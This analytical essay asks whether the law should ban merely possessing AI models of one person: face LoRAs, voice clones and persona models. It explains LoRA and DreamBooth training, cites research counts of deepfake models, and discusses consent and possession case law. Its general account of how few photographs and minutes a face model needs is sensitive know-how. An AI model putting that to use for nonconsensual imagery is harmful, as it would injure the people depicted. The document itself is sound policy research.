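# Banning possession of AI models of a particular person: voice clones, face models and persona models

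## What a model of one person is and how it is made

A personal model is an AI file made to reproduce the face, voice or manner of one identified person. Someone with a few photographs of an acquaintance, or a few minutes of their recorded speech, can make one on a home computer or through an online service, then use it to generate any number of new pictures or recordings of that person. Most laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound of a real person) cover these pictures and recordings, whereas a ban on possession would make it illegal to have the model itself, even for someone who had never used it.

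How workable such a ban would be depends a good deal on what form the model takes. It can be a hundred megabytes of numbers on a hard disk, a line of text, or an entry on a company's server that the user never sees.

### What a law can aim at

Every AI-made likeness depends on a base model, a large general model that can produce many kinds of image, sound or text and is not about any one person. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, are base models for images. Both are "open" models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) uses that word for models whose weights (the numbers that fix how a model turns input into output) anyone can download, then run and alter on their own machine without the developer's oversight.

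The personal model comes next. It lets a base model that can draw a generic woman of forty draw one particular woman. The output comes last and is the picture or clip itself. US bills use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made image, video or recording of an identifiable person.

Suppose a man fine-tunes Flux, an image model from Black Forest Labs, on twenty photographs of a neighbour and then makes a picture of her speaking at a public meeting she never attended. A rule about base models would apply to Black Forest Labs and everyone who downloaded Flux, nearly all of whom have no connection to the neighbour. A rule about outputs would apply to the picture, and to the man once he had made or posted it. A rule about personal models would apply to the file produced by the fine-tuning, which existed before the picture and would remain if he deleted the picture.

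### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a small set of examples so that it does one thing well. A neural network is mostly a long series of matrices (rectangular grids of numbers, called weights), and training adjusts those numbers until the output improves. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them, so each fine-tuned version is a full copy as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues set out to avoid this in *LoRA* (2021). They were working with GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion weights took up 350 gigabytes per copy.

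Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original matrix alone and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a matrix in the base model, W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses, and the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. Whoever trains the LoRA picks r, which is called the rank.

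All the saving comes from keeping r small, but this limits what the correction can be, because every row of it is a mixture of the same r rows of A. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit within this limit. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. Training begins with B set to zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model, and only A and B change during training.

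FLUX.1-schnell, one of the Flux base models, makes a convenient example. The part of it that draws has about 12 billion weights, and Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *NanoFLUX*, give the size of the projection matrices in its attention layers as 3072 by 3072. One such matrix holds

3072 × 3072 = 9,437,184 numbers.

A rank-16 LoRA for that matrix needs a B of 3072 by 16 and an A of 16 by 3072:

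(3072 × 16) + (16 × 3072) = 98,304 numbers,

or about 1% of the original. At two bytes a number, which is a common way of storing them, the matrix takes up some 19 megabytes and its LoRA about 0.2. A LoRA covering 300 matrices of this size would come to 59 megabytes, against roughly 24 gigabytes for the 12 billion weights it modifies.

Those sums are in line with the files people share. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, put a typical image LoRA at about 100 megabytes and a full image model often at more than 5 gigabytes. The gap was wider for GPT-3. Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adaptations and the base model they share then needed about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

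A 100-megabyte file takes seconds to copy, and a cheap memory stick holds hundreds. Users post these files on hosting platforms (websites where people upload and download AI models, such as Civitai and Hugging Face), noting which base model each one works with. Anyone who downloads a file can adjust the strength of its effect with a single multiplier and can load several files at once, such as one for a face and one for a painting style. Deleting the original upload does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

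Small file size would still make a poor legal definition. Whoever trains a LoRA chooses its rank, and a higher rank makes a larger file. *EagleDepth* (2026) describes a LoRA of rank 256 for FLUX.2-klein-4B, a newer base model that is also 3072 wide. At that rank, the two thin matrices hold a sixth as many numbers as the square one. (This LoRA helps estimate how far away things are in a photograph, but it works by the same arithmetic as a face model.) A user can also do the addition once and save W′ in place of W. The likeness is then part of a file of many gigabytes that resembles any other image model, and a statute written for small add-on files would not cover it.

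A LoRA cannot produce a picture by itself, because it is only a set of corrections to particular numbers in a base model's matrices. Hu and colleagues point out that the 350-gigabyte model still has to be present when the LoRA is used. The base model also has to be compatible with the LoRA. Chen and colleagues report that pairing a LoRA with the wrong base model degrades the pictures and adds unpredictable flaws. If the matrices differ in size, the corrections cannot be added at all.

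A defendant charged with possessing such a file might fairly argue that it does nothing on its own, but this argument is probably not strong in practice, because base models are free and lawful to download and many people have them. Hawkins and colleagues found that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face together had 5 million downloads a month. Base models are also getting easier to run. Chavhan and colleagues compressed FLUX.1-schnell enough to make a small picture on a phone in about 2.5 seconds, although a LoRA trained for the original would not fit the compressed version, because its matrices are half as wide.

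### Face models

A face model is a personal model, usually a LoRA, that makes an image or video model depict a particular person. Many are trained with a method that goes back to *DreamBooth* (2022), by Ruiz, Li and colleagues.

Words do not specify an individual exactly. However long the description, a base model draws somebody who fits it, and somebody else the next time. Ruiz and colleagues therefore gave the subject its own word. They captioned each of three to five photographs with a rare string of characters followed by the ordinary noun for the subject, as in "a [V] dog", and fine-tuned the model on these pairs until the string produced that dog and no other. The noun ties the new word to what the base model already encodes about dogs, including how one looks from behind, which the photographs may not show.

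Training on so few pictures tends to go wrong in two ways. The model repeats the poses in the photographs, and the ordinary word "dog" starts to produce the one dog. Ruiz and colleagues countered both by mixing in pictures of ordinary dogs that the base model had generated itself, so that training reduced the sum

error on the subject's photographs + λ × error on the ordinary pictures,

with λ, which sets how much the ordinary pictures count, at 1. About a thousand rounds of this took five minutes on one data-centre graphics chip. The 30 subjects in their own dataset were objects and pets, backpacks and stuffed toys among them, but the procedure is the same when the photographs show a human being.

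The original DreamBooth changed every layer of the model and so produced a full-size copy. Makers of face models now mostly use LoRA for this kind of training. Hawkins and colleagues collected the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024 and found that 80% were also tagged "LoRA". Some of the most popular were trained on around 200 photographs of the person, but many used as few as 20. According to the tutorials they found, training can take as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

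The file contains a B and an A matrix for each adapted matrix. It usually also has labels that name the base model it fits and perhaps the word that prompts the model to produce the subject. It does not contain the training photographs, and nobody can see a face by opening it, so anyone who wants to know whom it depicts has to trust the label or run the model.

A person's likeness can also be stored in something smaller than a LoRA. Textual Inversion, a method from the same year as DreamBooth, leaves the base model unchanged and stores only the new "word", as a short list of numbers. The likeness is weaker. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method stayed closer to the subject, they chose DreamBooth 68% of the time and Textual Inversion 22%.

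### Voice clones

A voice clone makes a speech or singing system sound like one person. The term covers both a trained model and a stored voice profile, which is much smaller, and the difference matters for who possesses what.

A trained voice model is similar to a face model. Someone makes it by taking a system that already handles many speakers and fine-tuning it on recordings of one. Several free programs that can be fine-tuned this way are voice converters, which take a recording of one person talking or singing and render it in another person's voice. *Transcription and translation of videos using fine-tuned XLSR Wav2Vec2 on custom dataset* (2024) gives ten minutes of audio as the recommended minimum for RVC, an open-source converter. So-VITS-SVC, another open-source converter, can work with a few minutes of the target speaker because it has already been trained on a wide range of voices,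 according to *Improving Data Augmentation-based Cross-Speaker Style Transfer for TTS with Singing Voice* (2024). Commercial services ask for more. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* recommends about 30 minutes for its "professional" clones, which do change the model's weights. Microsoft asks for between 30 minutes and 3 hours of speech, and training then takes 20 to 40 hours of computing.

A stored voice profile is made without fine-tuning, so the speech model doesn't change. Typecast's *Instant cloning* describes a typical arrangement, in which the customer uploads between 5 and 150 seconds of audio, the server extracts a speaker embedding (a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds), and the customer gets back an ID to use in later requests. Microsoft's equivalent needs one minute of speech and less than five seconds of processing. ElevenLabs' instant clones also leave the model's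 weights unchanged, and use the uploaded recording as a reference each time they generate speech. Like a LoRA, these profiles depend on a base model. Soniox's *Voice cloning* tells customers to recompute a voice before using it with a newly released speech model, and Alibaba Cloud requires customers to generate speech with the same model they named when they made the clone.

A person who trains an RVC model has a file on their own disk and can run it offline. A Typecast customer has only an ID, which is useless without Typecast's server, and ElevenLabs does not let customers export their clones. Google Cloud's Chirp 3 turns about ten seconds of audio into a "voice cloning key", a string of text that the customer keeps. Customers can make any number of these keys, and several devices can use the same one at once. The holder could email the key to someone else, but it produces no sound until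 Google's service processes it. A statute would have to specify whether the holder of such a key possesses a model of somebody's voice.

Unlike a program on a home computer, the companies can refuse a request. Google and Microsoft both require a recorded statement of consent from the speaker. ElevenLabs checks that the customer is present and taking part, but concedes that this cannot guarantee that the recording is of the customer.

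### Persona models

A persona model is a system set up to write, answer or converse as one identified person would. Its base model is a language model, and the part that makes it imitate that person can take at least three forms.

A persona can be stored in a model's weights. Hu and colleagues originally invented LoRA for language models, and a LoRA trained on someone's emails or posts consists of pairs of matrices, as a face model does. These matrices hold tendencies in style and subject matter but no readable text.

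A persona model can be stored as a database of the person's own words, cut into passages and indexed for searching. Software finds the passages closest to a user's question and gives them to an unmodified language model with an instruction to answer in the same style. Anyone who opens the database can read what the person wrote. Deleting a passage also keeps it out of later answers, which is much harder to do when a model's weights have been trained on it.

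The information about the person can also be in a page of plain written instructions, with a biography, some opinions and a few favourite turns of phrase. Any capable language model can use the page, so unlike a LoRA it is not tied to one base model. A novelist's notes on a character drawn from life would look much the same. This makes an offence hard to draft, because a definition wide enough to include the page also covers ordinary writing about people, and one limited to trained weights leaves out the simplest way to model a person. Builders can also combine all three methods.

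### From face swaps to the tools of 2026

Models of single people are older than text-to-image generators. The face-swap programs that spread online from late 2017 trained a network for one pair of people. A shared encoder compressed either face into a description of pose and expression, and a separate decoder for each person rebuilt the face from that description. Running the first person's expressions through the second person's decoder put the second person's face on the first person's performance. Each decoder was in effect a model of one person, and a good one took hundreds or thousands of pictures and many hours of training.

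By 2022, making a model of one person required fewer images. Ruiz and colleagues mention a method that tuned a face generator to one person from around 100 images, but it could only make faces. DreamBooth needed three to five images and could put its subject into any scene the base model could draw. The release of Stable Diffusion gave the public a base model to use with DreamBooth, and hobbyists soon adapted LoRA from language models to keep the files small. Civitai opened in November 2022, and Hawkins and colleagues date its first "Celebrity" model to that month. They also found that uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out.

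People still use LoRA. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, call it a common recipe for open models, and name FLUX.2, Ideogram 4 and Qwen-Image among the current ones. The weights of GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 5 Pro are not public, so nobody outside the companies that made them can train a LoRA for them. Users of those models attach a photograph to each request instead, so no model of the person is made.

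Ren and colleagues also describe a newer kind of identity profile, which a service trains once per person and keeps outside any image model. They work for Phota Labs, which offers this as a product, and they rate it best on a benchmark they designed, so the ranking deserves some caution. The profile is like a stored voice profile, but for faces, except that it works with several image models, open or closed, and needs no retraining when the underlying model changes. A definition of "personal model" that required a tie to one base model would already be out of date, because it would exclude these profiles.

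### Some legal terms

A person commits a possession offence by knowingly having a thing, whether or not they have used it. "Having" usually includes things a person controls as well as things in their hands, so it matters whether a voice clone is on the user's disk or on a company's server.

A person commits a supply offence by giving, selling or offering a thing to others, for example by uploading a face model to a hosting platform. Statutes on harmful tools punish supply more readily than possession, and merely holding a model of an identified adult may not be a crime anywhere.

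The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses of their name, face or voice. It exists mainly in US state law and developed around advertising and other commercial uses. The person enforces it by suing.

Under notice and takedown, a host must remove an item once someone properly notifies it that the item is unlawful. Hawkins and colleagues cite the European Union's Digital Services Act as a law that requires such procedures. The duty applies to the host, so it does not cover copies that users have already downloaded.

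## The case for regulating the personal model instead of the base model or the image

A rule about personal models needs to do better than the two obvious alternatives, which are a rule about base models and a rule about the pictures and recordings people make with them. The argument that it would do better goes roughly like this:

1. A personal model is reusable. Whoever has one can make any number of pictures, so deleting one picture leaves its maker able to produce the next.
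2. It depicts one identifiable person, so there is little doubt about whose consent matters.
3. It has few uses that do not involve that person.
4. It exists before any picture has spread, so the law can step in before the harm.
5. A rule about base models would burden everyone who uses them, and most of those people never make a likeness of anybody.
6. A rule about outputs applies only after someone has made the picture, and in practice only after someone else has found it.

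Researchers who study these files have argued for parts of this approach. Hawkins and colleagues want regulators to have power over people who create or use models of identifiable people without consent. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues argue in *It Takes a Forum* (2026) that current laws overlook the tools, and they would extend liability to people who build them, teach others to use them or ask for them. Neither proposal would ban merely having a model. The evidence is also much stronger for files that people publish than for files they keep to themselves.

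### What researchers have counted

Most information about the number of these files comes from Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues collected 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" there, which had 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Of the hundred most popular models, 97 depicted a woman, and the hundred together accounted for nearly a tenth of the downloads.

The widely quoted figure of 96% women comes from a different, smaller sample. The researchers took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with very few downloads. They read the names and descriptions and judged about 2,080 to be models of an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. The share among all 35,000 may well be similar, but nobody labelled them all.

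"Celebrity" was a loose term. More than a thousand of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded models. Half of them had uploaded only one, and one account had uploaded 975. The researchers took the training times and photograph counts from tutorials and model descriptions and did not test them.

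They did not generate any pictures either, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how good the likenesses were or what people did with them. Download counts are a poor guide to use, because one person may download the same file several times, and a single download may lead to thousands of pictures or none. The counts also leave out models that people trained at home and never uploaded.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, looked at demand instead. They collected 4,847 "bounties" from Civitai, which are paid requests that users compete to fulfil. The sample runs from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025, which is more than 15 months, though the paper describes it as 14. A language model sorted the requests by theme, and a human annotator checked those it marked as deepfakes. That left 323 requests for deepfakes of real people,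 about 7% of the total. Around nine in ten targeted women, and actors were the most frequently targeted profession.

Most bounties asked for a LoRA rather than a finished picture, which is evidence that buyers want the tool. But that majority covers bounties of every kind, including the 30% about fictional characters, so it does not show what share of the deepfake requests were for LoRAs. Ghosh and colleagues classed only 24 of the 323 as sexually explicit. They probably missed some, because the language model refused to process the most explicit images and judged those requests by their titles and descriptions. They also could not see what buyers made with the files after delivery.

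In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting platforms for image models that their developers advertised for purposes the platforms prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, dating from October 2022 to May 2026, of which 95% were LoRAs. Only 935 of the models, about 4%, were for the likeness of a real person, so the total is not a count of personal models. Three quarters were for sexual content and more than a third infringed intellectual property (a model could fall into several categories).

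Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people removed many of them from view, so the drop from 34,439 personal models to 935 is not good evidence that their number fell that far. The search method matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues queried each platform with 99 keywords such as "nudify" and "weapon", which could easily miss a file titled only with an actress's name. They treat their total as a lower bound, although they counted each version and each copy on another platform separately, which pushes it up. They could not measure use. Two companies offered 3,930 of these models as online services but did not disclose how often customers ran them.

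People who are not famous hardly appear in any of these figures. Someone who trains a face model of a colleague has little reason to upload it, since strangers would not want it. Medeiros and colleagues came closest to seeing such cases when they studied 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a 4chan thread about making fake sexual images. Their classifier found 6,098 posts requesting a celebrity and 190 requesting somebody the poster knew. The thread's guides linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 celebrities, all women. But when one user asked how to make such pictures of people from real life, another advised following the same guide with different photographs, and claimed to have made a LoRA of every girl they knew. That claim is anonymous and so is weak evidence of what the user did, but the advice is technically sound.

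### One file, many pictures

A personal model can be used again and again, and the forum data suggest that this matters to users. Of 17,702 posts asking for a picture on the 4chan thread, only 62 received a picture or a tool in reply, while a person who has the LoRA does not have to ask. Medeiros and colleagues also followed the few users who posted under a name. Seventy-one of them moved from talking to posting images, and 40 of those had previously interacted with someone who shared tools or guides. This fits the idea that access to tools leads onlookers to start making images, but it does not prove that the help caused the change, because keen users would seek out help anyway and more than 95% of posts were anonymous.

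The case for regulating the personal model is weaker when the model is easy to replace. If training takes 15 minutes and 20 photographs, someone who deletes a face model under a court order can make another the same afternoon, unless the order also covers the photographs or forbids retraining. Newer tools can work from one photograph without a stored personal model, which weakens the case further.

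Some evidence about actual use comes from those more general tools. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image tools running on Hugging Face, including some tools the investigators set up themselves. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of the sexual ones were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. So abuse is common where investigators have been able to monitor requests. The figures don't measure how many requests involved a personal model, and they may be better evidence about the tools that compete with personal models.

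### Knowing whom a file depicts

It was usually clear whom a model on Civitai was meant to depict, because uploaders tended to put the person's name in the title so that others could find it. This changed after Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users who put them back up on Hugging Face gave them names like "LORA" or "Test model". The word that activates a model is not a reliable clue either. Wang and colleagues found that many of these trigger words had little to do with what the model was for.

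Holders therefore differ in how easily they can tell who the subject is. A man who collected a woman's photographs and trained a model on them knows who she is, as does anyone who downloads a file with an actress's name on it. But Wang and colleagues also found two collections on Hugging Face that each held the same 9,982 files, and a person who copied one of those in bulk might have face models on their disk without knowing it.

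The claim that these files have few uses unrelated to the person has a related weakness. It is true almost by definition, but uses related to the person include birthday cards as well as fake nudes, and the same file can make both. Hawkins and colleagues found that 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). They suspect that uploaders hid sexual purposes to stay within Civitai's rules, and some descriptions support this. One uploader wrote that the training pictures were explicit and that the output leaned the same way. But users can make sexual pictures even with a face model that contains nothing sexual, by adding the sexual content in the request or with a second LoRA.

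### Before or after the harm

Critics of rules about outputs say they come too late. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found that 138 women, or one in fourteen of the women checked, and nine men appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it. Google still returned 47 records from one large deepfake site more than a month after the authorities had seized it. Shultz concludes that removing content cannot address harm that people have already produced, often with software on their own machines.

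This is a good argument for acting earlier, but it is less clear that a possession offence would do so. Shultz also found no lower exposure in countries with laws specifically on deepfakes, and attributes this to poor enforcement rather than bad policy. A possession offence would be even harder to enforce, because nobody else can see a LoRA on someone's home computer, while anyone, including the victim, can see a picture on a website. The police would usually find the model only when they searched the suspect's computer after the victim had come across a picture and complained, which is too late to prevent the harm.

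A host or a regulator can find publicly uploaded models before anyone has used them, which supports a rule against supplying them. For private files, a possession offence would have more modest benefits. It could give a court grounds to have the file destroyed, which would prevent anyone from making more pictures with it, and it could support a charge where prosecutors can't prove who made a particular picture. It might also deter some people, though none of these studies measured deterrence.

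A legislature can also regulate outputs before publication by making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, whether or not its maker shares it. Such a rule can apply within minutes of the model's first use, which removes much of the timing advantage of regulating the personal model. That advantage remains only while someone has a model but has made nothing with it, or nothing that anyone can prove.

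Whether the law should cover that period depends on how one defines the harm. If the harm is humiliation and damage to a reputation, it begins when other people see the picture, and punishing someone for the model means punishing preparation. If using a person's likeness for sex without their agreement is a wrong in itself, an offender can commit it in private, and the model is the tool. The second view has become more pressing. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make these images in private as the penalties for sharing them grow.

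### The burden of a rule about base models

The argument for regulating the personal model is stronger when the alternative is regulating the base model. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 7% were models of an identifiable person, so restricting Stable Diffusion to prevent them would have affected the other 93% as well. On Hugging Face, such models accounted for about one in two thousand monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion variants. These figures cover only published variants and leave out everyone who uses a base model unmodified.

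Flux is a harder case because models of identifiable people made up 29% of the Flux variants in the sample and, by December 2024, 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai. With shares that high, it is hard to describe face models as a marginal use that the developer could not have foreseen. The law could also impose a duty on developers without a ban, for instance by requiring them to remove sexual images from the training data or build in stronger filters. Hawkins and colleagues mention both measures but doubt that either would achieve much while anyone can fine-tune the model afterwards.

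Wang and colleagues ran harmful requests through 170 of the specialized models in their collection and 18 of the base models they were built on, which gives some idea of how responsibility divides between the two. Another AI system scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On requests that matched the specialized models' specialties, those models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07, so the base models could produce a good deal of harmful material on their own. But the score did not measure whether a picture looked like a particular person, which is what a face model adds.

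### Voice clones

There is little comparable evidence on voice models. *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history* (2024) describes communities of hobbyists who shared singing-voice models, including several each of Michael Jackson, Eminem and Ariana Grande and many more of lesser-known singers. The paper links to a Hugging Face page of these models, and its example uses a Taylor Swift model from that page. This shows that people share voice models much as they share face models, but the paper doesn't give the total number of models, the number of downloads or a breakdown of whose voices they copy.

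Other evidence consists of incidents. *Not My Voice!* (2024) lists dozens, including a voice clone that harmed a Singaporean singer's career and a song that used Bad Bunny's voice against his wishes. Such a list cannot show how common the problem is. It also usually does not establish whether the person responsible had a trained model, a stored profile on a company's server or only a recording, and a possession offence would treat these very differently. Outsiders cannot count the voice profiles that companies hold because companies do not publish them.

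The finding that 96% of face models depict women should not be applied to voice clones. Several of the known harms from voice clones are different, such as phone fraud and lost work for voice actors, and there is no reason to expect the same victims.

### Consent as the dividing line

Consent is the obvious way to separate good files from bad ones. Hugging Face's policy already forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any model description they examined. A face model of an actress that a stranger trained from film stills clearly fails this test.

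Consent is hard to verify because it depends on what happened between two people, and nothing in the model file proves it. In three of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the requester claimed to be asking for a model or picture of themselves. In a fourth, the requester said that the photographs were of his wife, after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. These claims may all have been true, but nobody on the site could check them, and the woman in the photographs had no way to confirm or deny what he said.

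Companies that make voice clones can do more to verify consent, though this makes their services less convenient. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system that requires a live reading for fine-tuned clones and compares it with the uploaded voice. For instant clones, the system relies on the customer's word that the speaker agreed, which the paper concedes is the only barrier to misuse. A hobbyist running a free program at home does not have to give that assurance.

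A law that exempts "consensual" models also needs to define consent. *Not My Voice!* recounts that the voice-over artist Greg Marston signed a contract in 2005 without realizing that it allowed unlimited AI use of his voice, and later found his voice on sale as a service. Remie Clarke had the same experience with a contract from 2020. Both had given permission on paper. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how AI systems understand conversations between several speakers, takes the stricter view that a licence to use someone's recordings does not amount to consent to clone their voice. Without a definition in the statute, courts would have to decide whether permission like Marston's and Clarke's is enough.

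People may also want to withdraw consent. Suppose a woman lets her boyfriend train a face model of her for holiday cards, and they separate a year later. If her original agreement still counts, he may keep a tool for making pictures of her, even though she now fears what he could do with it. If she can withdraw her consent, he becomes an offender just by keeping the file, so the law would have to give him notice and time to delete it.

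### Lawful uses

A carefully drafted consent exception would protect several valuable uses. One is voice banking, in which people with motor neurone disease (ALS) or another illness that threatens their speech record themselves while they still can, so that a communication device can later speak in a voice like their own. Someone besides the patient usually has a copy of the voice model, such as a speech therapist, a relative or the device's manufacturer, so the exception would have to cover them too. It should also allow for patients who have already lost their speech and have only old recordings. They may consent to a clone, but they cannot read out the spoken consent statement that Google and Microsoft require.

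An actor may also license a face model to a studio for a single film, and the studio then possesses it lawfully for as long as the contract lasts. Performers can give permission to the public at large too. According to *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history*, the musician Grimes spoke in favour of people using her voice in AI remixes, possibly under a licensing system. A fan with a model of her voice would have her general approval but no document naming him. The simplest case is someone who trains a model on their own photographs. They wrong nobody, and would need protection only from having to prove who is in the pictures.

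A consent rule is harder to apply to research. *VIPBench* (2026), a test of how well listeners recognize voices, cloned the voices of 100 public figures. The listeners had consented and an ethics board had approved the procedure, but the approval was for a study built on recordings that were already public. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) is a more awkward example. It cloned the voices of professional voice actors to measure the harm that cloning does to them, and states plainly that the actors had not consented. The researchers kept the clones for internal measurement and offered actors a way to have their data removed. A strict consent rule would make these clones as unlawful as a fraudster's. Someone could think the researchers should have asked first and still not want them prosecuted.

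Satire is harder to accommodate, since satirists do not ask their targets for permission and would often be refused. A comedy programme might train a voice clone of a prime minister for a weekly sketch, and a swindler might train an identical one to phone the prime minister's supporters for money. Neither has consent, so they differ in intent, and until they act the file itself may be the only evidence of that intent. A legislature could exempt satire by name, limit the offence to models of private individuals or to sexual purposes, or require proof of harmful intent. If it required such proof, prosecutors would often have to wait for messages or pictures that reveal what the file was for, and would lose most of the advantage of acting early.

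## How possession offences work, and which precedents fit a model file

To prove possession, a prosecutor normally has to show that the defendant had control of the thing and knew they had it. Some offences also require an intent to use it for something harmful. That requirement matters a great deal for models of a particular person, because a satirist and a fraudster can have identical clones of a prime minister's voice.

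### Control and knowledge

Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, explains that under New York law a person possesses anything over which they exercise "dominion or control", even if they have never touched it and it belongs to someone else. It is generally enough that they could have picked it up or stopped others from doing so. Several people can possess the same thing at once. If a couple share a computer and both know it contains a face model of their neighbour, both may possess the model.

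New York's code counts possession only if the person was aware of their control for long enough to have ended it. Under that rule, someone who opens an email attachment, realizes it is a face model of a colleague and deletes it at once would have a good answer to a charge.

It is harder to say how much the holder must know about what they have. In *Warner*, an English drugs case of the 1960s, a man with a box of drugs said he thought it contained scent. The House of Lords held, roughly, that someone who knows they have a box usually possesses its contents too, unless they are completely mistaken about what is inside and have had no good opportunity to look. A LoRA is harder to check than a box because the holder has to run it to see whom it depicts. A fair rule would therefore require proof that the holder knew a particular file was a model of a real person, which would protect someone who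 had copied a large collection in bulk.

Some possession offences are easier to prove. When Dubber wrote, some American drug laws allowed courts to convict people who did not know what they had, and a few states allowed it even if they did not know they had anything. New York also presumed that a person in the same car or room as illegal drugs knowingly possessed them, and left that person to persuade the jury otherwise. A similar presumption for shared computers would put a student at risk of conviction for a flatmate's face models.

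### Deleted, cached and cloud-stored files

In *R v Porter* (2006), police in England had found thousands of child abuse images on a man's computers. He had deleted many of them and emptied the recycle bin, so he could not open them again without special software. The Court of Appeal held that a person who can no longer retrieve an image no longer has custody or control of it. Possession therefore depends partly on the defendant's skills and equipment, and an expert with recovery software might still possess a deleted file when a novice would not.

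The same reasoning applies to a face model. A man who deletes his LoRA and cannot recover it no longer possesses it, although a prosecutor could still charge him for the earlier months if the computer's records proved he had it then. He does not remain in possession merely because the file is still on a public website, since he has no more control over that copy than anyone else.

People may have cached files without knowing it. Web browsers automatically save copies of what they display, and many users never look at them. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a man who did not know about his browser's cache, and could not access its files, should not be held responsible for the thousands of images in it. Software for running AI models also keeps copies. Hugging Face's standard download tool stores them in a cache folder, so a person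 who tried a face model once may still have it a year later. They would be easier to convict than Kuchinski because they requested the file, but they may honestly believe it is gone.

Ordinary cloud storage causes less trouble, because customers can open, copy and delete their own files. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) describes the failed appeal of a man serving ten years for offences based on files in his Dropbox account. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026), the defendant, Adam Blocker, argued on appeal that Dropbox had in effect searched on the government's behalf when it reported him to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children. The appeal did not depend on whether files on Dropbox's servers could be in his possession.

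A voice profile at Typecast or ElevenLabs is a harder case than a Dropbox file, because the customer can use it but never has a copy, and the company can disable it at any time. A court might find that the customer controls the profile, since the customer decides what the voice will say, or that the customer only subscribes to a service. A legislature that wants to cover these profiles should say so in the statute, because courts in the older cases assumed that the holder had a copy.

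### Child abuse images and private possession in the United States

Bans on child abuse images are the best-established bans on merely having a digital file. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder planned to do anything with the images. The main justification is that the images record the abuse of real children, that circulating them harms those children again, and that people who collect them create demand for more.

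England's Criminal Justice Act 1988 gives a defence to anyone who had a legitimate reason for having an image, who had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. US federal law has a narrower defence for someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them or reports them to the police.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits possession bans in the United States. It does not protect obscene material, which is, broadly, sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value, so states may ban its sale. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), where officers had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish him for merely possessing them there. The Court rejected Georgia's argument that it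 could control what people watch in private to protect their minds from obscenity.

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) put child abuse images in a separate category, which states may ban even if the images are not legally obscene. Paul Ferber had sold two films of boys to an undercover officer. The Court reasoned that making such films requires abusing children, selling them pays for more abuse, and the films have almost no value to weigh against this harm.

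Ferber was a seller, so his case left open whether *Stanley* protected a person who kept the same material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) held that it did not. Police had found four photographs in Osborne's house. The Court said Ohio was trying to protect the children in them by destroying the market for such material, and could therefore punish everyone in the distribution chain, including the final owner.

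Congress went further in 1996 and banned pictures that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-made pictures with no child involved. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on a real victim. The Court rejected the government's arguments that abusers could use the pictures to groom children, that the pictures would encourage abuse and keep the market for real images alive, and that prosecutors would soon be unable to tell real from fake. Congress replied in 2003 with a narrower law that covers obscene pictures of minors even if the minor does not exist.

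*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) applied these decisions to AI. Judge Lee wrote the opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, which ruled on 25 August. The government alleged that Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, made hundreds of sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor. It accepted that none of the charged images depicted a real child. A trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

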